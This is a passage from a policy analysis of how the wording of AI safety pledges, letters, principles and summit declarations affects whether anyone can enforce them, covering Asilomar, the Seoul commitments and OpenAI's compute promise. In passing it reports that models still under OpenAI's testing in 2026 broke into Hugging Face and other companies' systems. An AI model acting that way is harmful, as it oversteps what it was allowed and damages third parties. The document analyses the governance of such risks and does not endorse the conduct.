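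No leading lab announced the pause. Peter Reiner, who signed the letter, thought it had given companies some cover for being careful, but admitted that nobody could know whether they would have moved faster without it.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing AI's extinction risk deserved the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but not who should do what. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that with longer statements "people might object to small details".

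This time Altman signed, along with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Altman's main objection to the pause letter was more likely its demand to pause than its lack of nuance, since a 22-word sentence has even less room for nuance. Meyer suspected that lab leaders liked a text that did not limit their future options. The new text also drew a different group of signers, without Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, two of the best-known signers of the pause letter.

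Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met President Biden about AI regulation in May, before the organisers published the extinction statement. Seven companies made safety commitments to the White House less than two months after the statement, but given the earlier meeting, the statement may not have prompted them.

A short text can make a very strong demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had 134,015 signatures in 2026, according to the institute's list of open letters, up from an earlier count of 71,390 that included 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Supporters included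 eight Nobel laureates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, according to an institute newsletter.

Neither condition for lifting the prohibition has a test or a designated judge, so it is unclear who decides when public buy-in is strong. This vagueness would work against the companies, because the prohibition would stay in place while people argued about whether the conditions were met. Under a promise to stop once a risk becomes "serious", development could continue while people argued about whether the risk was serious.

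No government has adopted the prohibition, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged them to, since several had said that they would like more time or would slow down if they could. One commenter replied that the text should make it clearer that signers would be bound only if the whole world coordinated. Such a clause might have won more signers, as conditional pledges do when companies fear acting alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei signed, did something similar by explaining that every company was under competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

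None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, while the public could sign the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, so comparing 1,324 names with 134,015 means very little. The organisers also recruited differently. The extinction statement's organisers first approached a few prominent experts, and the statement then reached the labs. AI also changed, from GPT-4 in 2023 to models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so an employee who refused to sign any statement in 2023 might have signed one by July 2026 almost regardless of its wording.

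Following the same person from one letter to the next, as with Altman, removes some of these differences, but the demands still changed in both strength and precision. Separating the two effects would require sending different versions of one letter, for example with and without a deadline, to randomly chosen groups of employees and comparing how many signed.

### What happened after July 2026

The clearest sign of *Pacing the Frontier*'s influence is that other people have adopted its wording. Sanders did, and so did the state lawmakers who wrote to AI companies on 4 September. Their letter, on the New York State Assembly website, called for coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier". The lawmakers wanted the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. *Pacing the Frontier* had made a different request. In it, employees asked the federal government for help and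 did not ask companies to start pacing.

What companies did is harder to credit to the statement. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and the pause came before the statement. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI locked down a model called Astra in August after invoking the "critical" risk threshold in its own safety policy. That explains the lockdown more directly than an employee letter does.

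On 11 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, so the employees' statement cannot have started the calls for a slowdown. It may have helped by showing executives how many people at rival companies shared their worry. Schulman cited this common knowledge as a reason for signing, but there is no evidence that the statement changed any executive's decision.

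The voluntary federal reviews of advanced models were not a response to the statement either, because the government was already setting them up under an executive order of 2 June. On 4 August, officials told several companies that they would not publish the framework for these reviews, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). On 9 September, a coalition was still asking President Trump to release it, in a letter published by the US advocacy group ARI (2026).

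On 13 September, Trump publicly rejected the executives' appeal for an AI slowdown, two days after they made it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive. On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) still described Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is".

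Days later, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. It came two months after the employees' statement, but several other pressures came in between or shortly before. These included the Hugging Face breach, which a group of AI leaders had written to Trump about on 30 July in a letter published by ARI (2026), and the executives' appeal. The employees may have added to the pressure, but the order of events cannot show how much, or whether Trump would have signed without them.

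## Principles and declarations adopted by consensus

At a meeting that works by consensus, a few people who dislike a phrase can have it removed, whereas an open letter loses only one signature for each person who refuses to sign over a phrase. Consensus therefore favors wording that almost nobody objects to, and people usually find less to object to in general wording.

The number of specific details a principle can include depends on how much support it needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone at a meeting supports a bare principle, and that each detail added to it (a date, a number, a named duty) loses 4% of the remaining supporters. Under majority rule, the principle could include 16 details and keep about 52% support (0.96^16). If it needs 90% support, it could include only two, because a third would reduce support to about 88% (0.96^3). If all of 100 people must agree, even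 one detail would probably prevent adoption, since about four of them would object.

Like the earlier toy model, the calculation leaves out details that win people over. It also leaves out what happens if the meeting fails to agree. Two conferences at Asilomar, California, the 1975 one on genetic engineering and the 2017 one on AI, suggest that the consequences of failing to agree matter a great deal.

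### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The organisers of the Asilomar conference started with a long list of opinions about how to manage AI and reports on its opportunities and threats. They looked for overlaps, simplified the list, surveyed the attendees before the conference and rewrote the list. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes produced several competing versions of one. The organisers then asked all attendees which versions they supported. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

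The often repeated 90% approval figure is right, at least by the organisers' count, but it applies to each principle separately. If a tenth of attendees rejected each of the 23 principles, the average would be 2.3 rejections per person, and with the rejections spread evenly, every attendee could have rejected at least two. The voters were also a small group. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* puts attendance at just over 100.

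Anyone who signed later had to accept the finished list as a whole or not sign. At one point the institute's page of *AI Principles* listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signatories. The encyclopedia entry, presumably using figures from a later date, gives 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, and names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the signatories. On either count, about two thirds of the signatories did not work in AI or robotics and had little opportunity to breach most of the principles.

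The Asilomar list has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The fifth principle, race avoidance, is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. It doesn't set a standard that a critic could use to show a breach. Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. Whether it cut corners depends on how long a proper test takes, which nobody settled at Asilomar. The principle also leaves unclear how one team alone can breach a duty to cooperate. A team that refuses to share its safety results might be in breach, or it might be protecting dangerous information.

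Employees, rivals or journalists could accuse a developer of racing, but the signers appointed nobody to decide whether the accusation was true.

The nineteenth principle, capability caution, is unusual because it concerns what people assume more than what they do. Under it, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because there is no consensus. A research funder might breach it by refusing to fund any work on superhuman AI in the belief that such AI is impossible. But a funder who had studied the question could reply that this was a conclusion, not an assumption. In any case, few people would want a body with the power to punish scientists for such a view.

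The signers' comments show that they could endorse a principle without agreeing on what it implied. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted capability caution as a general scientific attitude but added that "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an urgent danger. He was far more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the same principle to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that. The two would probably spend a research budget quite differently without either of them breaching the principle.

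A few of the principles are more definite. One says that if an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, it should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. This specifies a setting, an output and someone to inspect it, so a lawyer could check whether a court's software complied. The principle still passed the 90% threshold, perhaps because very few participants sold software to courts.

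### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The 2017 organisers chose the site of a much more famous meeting, on the risks of genetic engineering. By 1973, biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA that bacteria would copy. Some feared they might create a new disease by accident.

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter of about a page, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in the journal Science. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

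- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already carry;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA in bacteria called plasmids.

They asked researchers only to weigh carefully a broader class of experiments, those joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. Several of the signers worked in the field and were giving up experiments of their own, so the letter was a commitment as well as a request. It was short, and a biologist could tell before starting an experiment whether it was on the list. As far as is known, researchers around the world complied.

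The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975, with about 140 participants. According to *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1975), they agreed to classify experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk and matched each class to a level of containment. Containment could be physical, such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms, or biological, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could use a minimal-risk laboratory for work with bacteria that already swap genes in nature, but needed a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria to put animal virus DNA into bacteria. The participants also agreed to postpone some experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and the use of cultures over ten litres to make harmful products.

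NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They specified four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, and required local committees to check the arrangements. Researchers with NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

The 1975 participants also sought near-consensus, and only a handful voted against the final statement, which the organisers had drafted the night before. Yet they agreed on a figure of ten litres, while the 2017 participants agreed to avoid strong assumptions. A likely reason is that the 1975 participants needed an agreement to go back to work, whereas nobody in 2017 needed the principles to carry on with their research. Without an agreement in 1975, the deferral would have dragged on, and politicians might have written the rules instead. Lawyers at the meeting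 also warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. The scientists needed the details to know which work they could resume.

After 1976 the rules held fairly well, partly because few laboratories had the skills to do the work, most of those in the US depended on federal money, and scientists had to describe their methods to publish. All three factors in the enforcement formula from earlier were reasonably high, though not perfect. *Recombinant DNA: NIH Rules Broken in Insulin Gene Project* (Wade, 1977) reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a plasmid before NIH certified it. The researchers had destroyed the material, and outsiders learned of the episode only months later. But because NIH kept a list of certified plasmids, nobody had to argue about whether this one was certified. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California,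 Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without the approvals that NIH required, and NIH took away some of Cline's grants.

Frontier AI shares only some of these features. It also has few leading laboratories, but they get their money from investors and customers who mostly want faster progress, so no single funder can make safety a condition of funding. Specifying the experiments is also harder. A biologist in 1974 knew which DNA would go into the bacterium, whereas an AI developer can state how much computing a training run will use but may not know what the model can do until afterwards.

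### What the historians object to

Historians have been less impressed by Asilomar than scientists have. Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, argues that the scientists defined the problem as one of laboratory accidents, which they were qualified to solve themselves. The organisers deliberately kept topics such as biological weapons and whether people should alter human genes at all off the agenda. They might never have reached agreement otherwise, but their rules were precise partly because they had narrowed the subject. Drafters of AI principles usually keep the subject wide and let the wording become vague.

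In *Genetic Alchemy*, Krimsky (1982) makes the related complaint that nearly everyone with a vote was a scientist, and many had a stake in the outcome. NIH was also judging research that it paid for and wanted to succeed. People who lived near the laboratories had no say until local politicians intervened. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of ordinary residents studied the matter for months, then let the work go ahead with some safeguards beyond those of NIH. This suggests that public involvement would not necessarily have wrecked the agreement.

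Hurlbut (2015), in *Remembering the Future*, objects to how people have since used the story of Asilomar. In the popular version, responsible scientists spot a danger, and the law follows their lead. Hurlbut thinks this story gives scientists the authority to decide which dangers the public should discuss, and when. The AI researchers who chose the same conference centre in 2017 were presumably drawn to the popular version.

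A commitment can be easy to enforce and still cover the wrong things. The critics did not accuse biologists of ignoring the rules, and some participants came to think the rules had been too strict. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it, and NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

### Do ethics codes change what people do?

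The 2017 principles might work without enforcement if reading them changed how researchers behave. The most direct test of such an effect in computing used the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short scenarios that posed ethical problems at work. They explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM code and found that this had no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

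The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. If its 168 participants were split evenly, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more on any single yes-or-no scenario. The choices were also hypothetical, made in a survey. In a real dispute, a code might help more, because an engineer who refuses an order can point to it, or less, because the engineer is under pressure from a deadline and a manager.

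Studies of moral reminders have a similar record. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) found that students cheated less on a paid puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a repeat of the experiment in 19 laboratories with over 4,000 students. Among students who had the chance to cheat, those given the reminder claimed 0.11 more solved puzzles on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

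Enforcing a code seems to matter more than having one. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), combined decades of research on unethical choices at work. Once the researchers accounted for other features of an organisation, having a code made no detectable difference, but people whose organisations enforced their codes made fewer unethical choices. The evidence was mostly survey correlations, so well-run organisations may simply be more likely to enforce their codes. Even so, the finding is more consistent with the recombinant DNA case than with the idea that good principles persuade people on their own.

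### Principles as a source of later rules

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt (2019), explains why broad principles might fail in AI even though they work tolerably well in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty. They have a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying principles such as "do no harm" to cases, and they can lose their licences. AI developers have little of this, and their duties run largely to their employers. Mittelstadt also suspects that agreement on words such as "fairness" hides political disagreements that return as soon as somebody has to build a system. Weld and Yampolskiy's readings of capability caution are a good example.

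Defenders of principles often reply that principles set the agenda for later rules. The best case for this is the European Union, where an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, including human oversight, robustness and transparency. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the group's guidelines and turns several of the requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems. But the Commission had set up the group to advise on policy and would itself propose the law, which gave the group's principles a route into legislation that principles from a private conference don't have.

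The California Legislature reproduced the Asilomar AI Principles in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), which does not bind developers. The principles may also have influenced the company safety policies that SB 53 made compulsory two years later, but that influence would be hard to show.

Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, largely concedes that principles are a poor starting point for writing rules. Seger sees their main value as cultural, because they can change which concerns people in the field regard as normal and respectable. This is plausible for the 2017 conference, which associated prominent AI researchers with worries that many of their colleagues then found eccentric. Tests of individual decisions, such as the one with the ACM code, could not confirm or refute Seger's claim.

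### Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments negotiating a declaration usually need the agreement of every state that will sign, which is stricter than requiring 90% agreement. A state that dislikes the result can still stay out, so the host has to choose between a weaker text and fewer signers.

| Text | Most definite duty | Date for a safety measure | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Identify shared risks and build national policies on them | None, though the signers planned to meet again in 2024 | Neither the US nor China: both signed |
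| Paris, February 2025 | Broad aims, such as open, inclusive and sustainable AI | None | US, UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary measures led by industry | None | Neither the US nor China: both signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Developers build ways to shut down their models | None | US, China, Google, Meta |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | People can appeal to a human in the gravest decisions | None | Unclear, because there is no list of signers |

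At Bletchley, governments including the US and China acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but left each country to decide what to do about it. Companies made more definite promises at the next summit, in Seoul.

The Paris AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025), had a wider agenda and a declaration with less on safety. The UK refused to sign. Twycross (2025), a UK minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "enough practical clarity" on global governance. If so, vague wording led the UK not to sign. That may not be the full explanation, because the UK had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, which was little more practical. The US also refused to sign, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned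 at the summit against excessive regulation, so more detail on safety might have won over the UK but not the US.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026, President Macron of France tried a different approach, in which governments and companies signed the same declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, although the US did not sign. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power.

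The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, is unevenly worded. Developers promise, without qualifiers, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. An inspector with access could check whether a shutdown mechanism exists and works. Governments promise confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns without retaliation, and a journalist could find out whether a country has one.

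The wording on outside testing, which would let somebody check the other promises, is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let in an outside evaluator could argue that refusing one is consistent with its existing practices. The signers also agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format, but there is no deadline, so a company can delay indefinitely without being in breach.

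The list of signers is a little uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and says it remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch page, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI, which may have withdrawn or been omitted by mistake. The wording also differs. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian version does not mention verification there. The word creates no duty in that passage, so the difference hardly matters in practice, but a court would want to know which text the parties had agreed to.

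### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then ran confidential talks on the wording and published ten principles on 4 December. The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) lists their headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Few companies would disagree with these statements, and few would admit that one of their own product launches was imprudent.

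The text under the headings is more definite. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on a report by Politico, describes a set of "practical implications" for each principle. For example, when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about someone's health, education, security or treatment by the courts, that person should be able to appeal to a human. A patient refused treatment could find out whether such an appeal existed. But the hospital, which did not take part in the talks, would usually provide it, so an AI developer can support this right while giving up very little.

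It is also unclear which companies, if any, have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants from those companies and others "who have contributed to the development" of the principles, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, notes that there is no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne publicly welcomed the principles, which is some evidence that the company supports them, but a company whose employee only attended could reasonably deny having promised anything.

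The foundation presents the principles as values against which people might judge their choices, not as rules. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and regulators could later quote them back to companies. That would work best with the practical implications, since a critic can point to a missing appeal more easily than to a lack of prudence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but argued that companies cannot keep deciding alone what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

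## How wording leaves room to escape a promise

"Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "as appropriate" both let a company do more or less what it likes, but for different reasons. Nobody has defined prudence, whereas "as appropriate" hands the decision to the company, so a drafter would have to repair the two phrases differently. Both are loopholes, meaning readings or omissions that let a party defeat a commitment's purpose without plainly breaching its words. Eight kinds are common in AI pledges:

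| Loophole | What to look for | Wording that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | A key word that people can reasonably read in different ways, such as "severe" | A definition with a test, such as "more than 10^26 computing operations" |
| Discretionary qualifier | "As appropriate", "where feasible", or "should" in place of "will" | "Always, except in these cases", with a published reason for each exception |
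| Trigger judged by the promiser | "If we determine that", or a condition with no judge | "If the evaluator named below finds that" |
| Missing date | A duty with no deadline, or a total over several years with no instalments | "By 1 March, and every quarter after that" |
| Missing baseline | A percentage, or a word such as "more", with no figure to measure it against | The starting figure, published with the promise |
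| Unnamed actor | A passive verb, or a loose group such as "trusted actors" | A named office or body for each task |
| Changeable scope | A duty tied to a category that the promiser can redraw, such as "safety work" | A list of what the duty covers, which the promiser cannot shorten alone |
| Right to amend | "May evolve" or "we will update this policy" | Notice before any change, and no change for models already in training |

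Some of these overlap. A term is undefined if readers can't tell what it covers, whereas a scope is changeable if they can tell but the company can later change what it covers, for example by relabelling a team. To find the loopholes that matter, it helps to ask what a company that wants to do as little as possible would do under each clause.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The pledge that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 has an opening, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In AGORA's copy, "as appropriate" appears four times, "should" eight times and "if at all" once.

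| Part | What the companies promise | Qualifiers | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework by the summit in France | None | Undefined term: no minimum content |
| Opening | Follow current best practices, such as testing models by attacking them | None | Undefined term: "best practices" |
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life | "as appropriate" ×2, "should" ×2 | Discretionary qualifier |
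| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check for breaches | "as appropriate" ×1, "should" ×3 | Trigger judged by the promiser |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | None | Missing date |
| IV | Set out what happens at a threshold, and in the extreme do not develop or deploy | None | Trigger judged by the promiser |
| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | "should" ×1 | Missing baseline: no amount |
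| VI | Adhere to I–V, with roles and "sufficient resources" | None | Undefined term and unnamed actor |
| VII | Be open about how they carry out I–VI | "as appropriate" ×1, "should" ×1 | Discretionary qualifier |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved | "if at all" ×1 | Discretionary qualifier |
| Note on thresholds | Make it possible to assess breaches | "should" ×1 | Unnamed actor: assess by whom? |

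Three of the four uses of "as appropriate" are in sentences that already contain "should". These sentences are about considering outside evaluations, consulting governments about thresholds, and giving governments information too sensitive to publish. The phrase "if at all" is also about outsiders. So the companies kept a lot of discretion over whether anyone else could see or judge what they did.

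The remaining "as appropriate" applies to risk assessment before and during training. A company could decide that testing is appropriate only after training ends, which would be too late if someone stole the model halfway through.

The words "if at all" weaken paragraph VIII less than they seem to. A company doesn't have to involve outsiders, but it still has to disclose whether it does. A company that involves none can comply by saying so, but that is awkward to admit, and critics can complain if it stays silent.

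A search for these three phrases would miss paragraphs III, IV and VI. Paragraph III requires the companies to "articulate" how they will find and apply safeguards, so a company could describe an excellent plan, carry it out badly and still comply with that paragraph. Paragraph VI does require them to adhere to the earlier paragraphs, but adhering to a duty to explain a plan might just mean explaining it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked which companies already complied with each paragraph, and marked V and VI "too meta to evaluate". The writer was fairly positive overall and thought the pledge more real than almost any other kind of commitment, but worried that few people read companies' safety policies closely, so a company might publish a nearly meaningless one without anybody noticing.

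The pledge defines frontier AI relative to the most advanced models, so its scope changes as those models improve. Read literally, the pledge doesn't cover any models from a company slightly behind the leaders. A model it covered in 2024 would also have dropped out of scope as better ones appeared, even though it had not become any safer.

The pledge also doesn't define "deploy", which might mean only releasing a model to customers or might include letting the company's own staff use it. The forum post calls it regrettable that the pledge had nothing on internal deployment, since much of the risk might come from companies using AI to develop more AI. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them, which makes this omission look more serious than it probably did in 2024.

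Finally, the companies reserved the right to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" as the science develops. The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise that promise too. On this reading, only the three outcomes listed above the paragraphs are fixed, one of which is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A company that changes its approach has to explain why in a public update, which outsiders can check, but it may publish the update after making the change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after a model neared one of its thresholds, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

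### A promise to publish and a promise to stop

Paragraph IV ends with the strongest-sounding duty. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds under paragraph II, and paragraph IV lets it continue if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below them.

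Whether a company must stop can depend on its own estimate of how well its safeguards work. Suppose it decides that a 1% chance of a model contributing to a catastrophe is intolerable, and its tests suggest a 3% chance without safeguards. If it estimates that its safeguards remove 80% of the risk, 0.6% remains and it may go ahead. If they really remove only half, 1.5% remains and it should have stopped. The company can proceed as long as it estimates that its safeguards remove more than two thirds of the risk, and the Seoul text doesn't assign anyone else to check that estimate.

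The wording also leaves smaller loopholes. The companies did not define "in the extreme". The duty applies if safeguards "cannot be applied", so a company could keep developing a model while it looked for safeguards, arguing that nobody had shown they could not be applied.

To prove a breach, an outsider would need to know the company's threshold, its test results, how well its safeguards worked, and whether it had carried on. The company may publish the threshold, but it controls most of the evidence on the other three.

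The duty to publish a safety framework by the summit in France is much easier to check. This deadline was slightly weaker than a fixed date because a postponed summit would have given the companies more time, but none of them controlled the summit's timing. The pledge also set no minimum content, so it can be unclear whether a document counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates the signers that have published a framework from those that have not. IBM fits neither group well because it had summarised its existing governance practices without setting out a framework for severe risks.

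The drafters seem to have seen the difficulty with thresholds, since they attached a note to that word in paragraph II: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Critics can argue that a company that sets its threshold at "unacceptable risk" has failed to meet this requirement. However, the note does not specify who must be able to make the assessment, so a company with private test results could assess a breach itself and consider the requirement met. Adding "by an outside evaluator with access to the test results" would have closed this loophole.

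The same note lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, or other factors. The choice affects how easily anyone can check whether a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator with access to a model can roughly test whether it is able to write working attack software. Judging whether the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 1% requires guessing how many people would misuse the model and how competent they are, and two honest evaluators' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

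A trigger that a company judges for itself can still lead it to act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" cyber threshold in its own framework. Partly for that reason, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI interpreted the trigger cautiously, treating uncertainty as a reason to act. But the Hugging Face breach had also just embarrassed the company, and if OpenAI had decided that Astra fell short of the threshold, outsiders would have had little evidence to dispute that.

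### Why governments and companies wanted flexibility

The two host governments wanted a large and varied group of signers. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading AI companies from different parts of the world to agree to the same commitments. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks at the time. A common threshold would have required the other thirteen signers, including one Chinese company and two from the United Arab Emirates, to accept a limit before they had worked out how to measure it.

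Beth Barnes, the head of METR, wrote in the same press release that international agreement on "red lines" was vital and that she was excited many parties had agreed to set them out. Strictly, they had agreed only that each company would draw its own lines. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, wanted thresholds to be compatible across companies and countries.

The companies' main argument for flexible wording was that the science was changing. Anna Makanju of OpenAI particularly welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", and Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that the industry would have to keep adapting its policies and frameworks. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, also saw flexibility as an advantage. People quoted in a government's press release are unlikely to criticise the deal it announces, but their argument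 has merit. Tests that were informative in 2024 would reveal little about 2026 models, so a pledge that permanently required those tests would by now be obsolete.

This argument is a good reason to let companies revise their tests and thresholds, but not to let them decide for themselves whether to share sensitive information with their governments, or to leave their estimates of residual risk unchecked by anyone else. The pledge could have left the methods open and still said who would judge compliance, much as the Australian nursing-home standards were broad but had inspectors. The companies presumably had other reasons for resisting this, such as protecting trade secrets and not wanting to give a government a veto over their products. Some might have refused to sign a stricter text, though how many is unknown.

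Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but wrote that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary commitment. On that view, the loopholes were tolerable because the pledge was only a first step. The loopholes matter more where no regulation followed.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

A promise with a number in it can leave as much room to escape as one full of qualifiers. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips). Later in the announcement, it said it would dedicate this amount "over the next four years".

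In the promise, "to date" meant July 2023, but OpenAI did not publish the baseline figure or explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It set no yearly instalments, and nobody outside the company was responsible for counting the computing power. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, a source familiar with the team said that OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

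The differences are large. Let C be the computing that the chips secured by July 2023 could do in a year, and assume that the capacity of OpenAI's fleet later grows to 10C a year.

| Reading of the promise | Compute per year | Share of a fleet of 10C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of C every year | 0.20C | 2% |
| 20% of C spread evenly over four years | 0.05C | 0.5% |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% | 0.01C, then 0.17C | 0.1%, then 1.7% |
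| 20% of everything OpenAI has | 2C | 20% |

Many people probably took the announcement to mean the last row, but the words "to date" rule that reading out. It would give the researchers forty times as much per year as an even spread of 20% of C. Under either of the two middle readings, the four-year total is 0.2C, which a fleet of 10C could deliver in about a week. OpenAI could therefore give alignment research almost nothing until June 2027 and still keep its promise.

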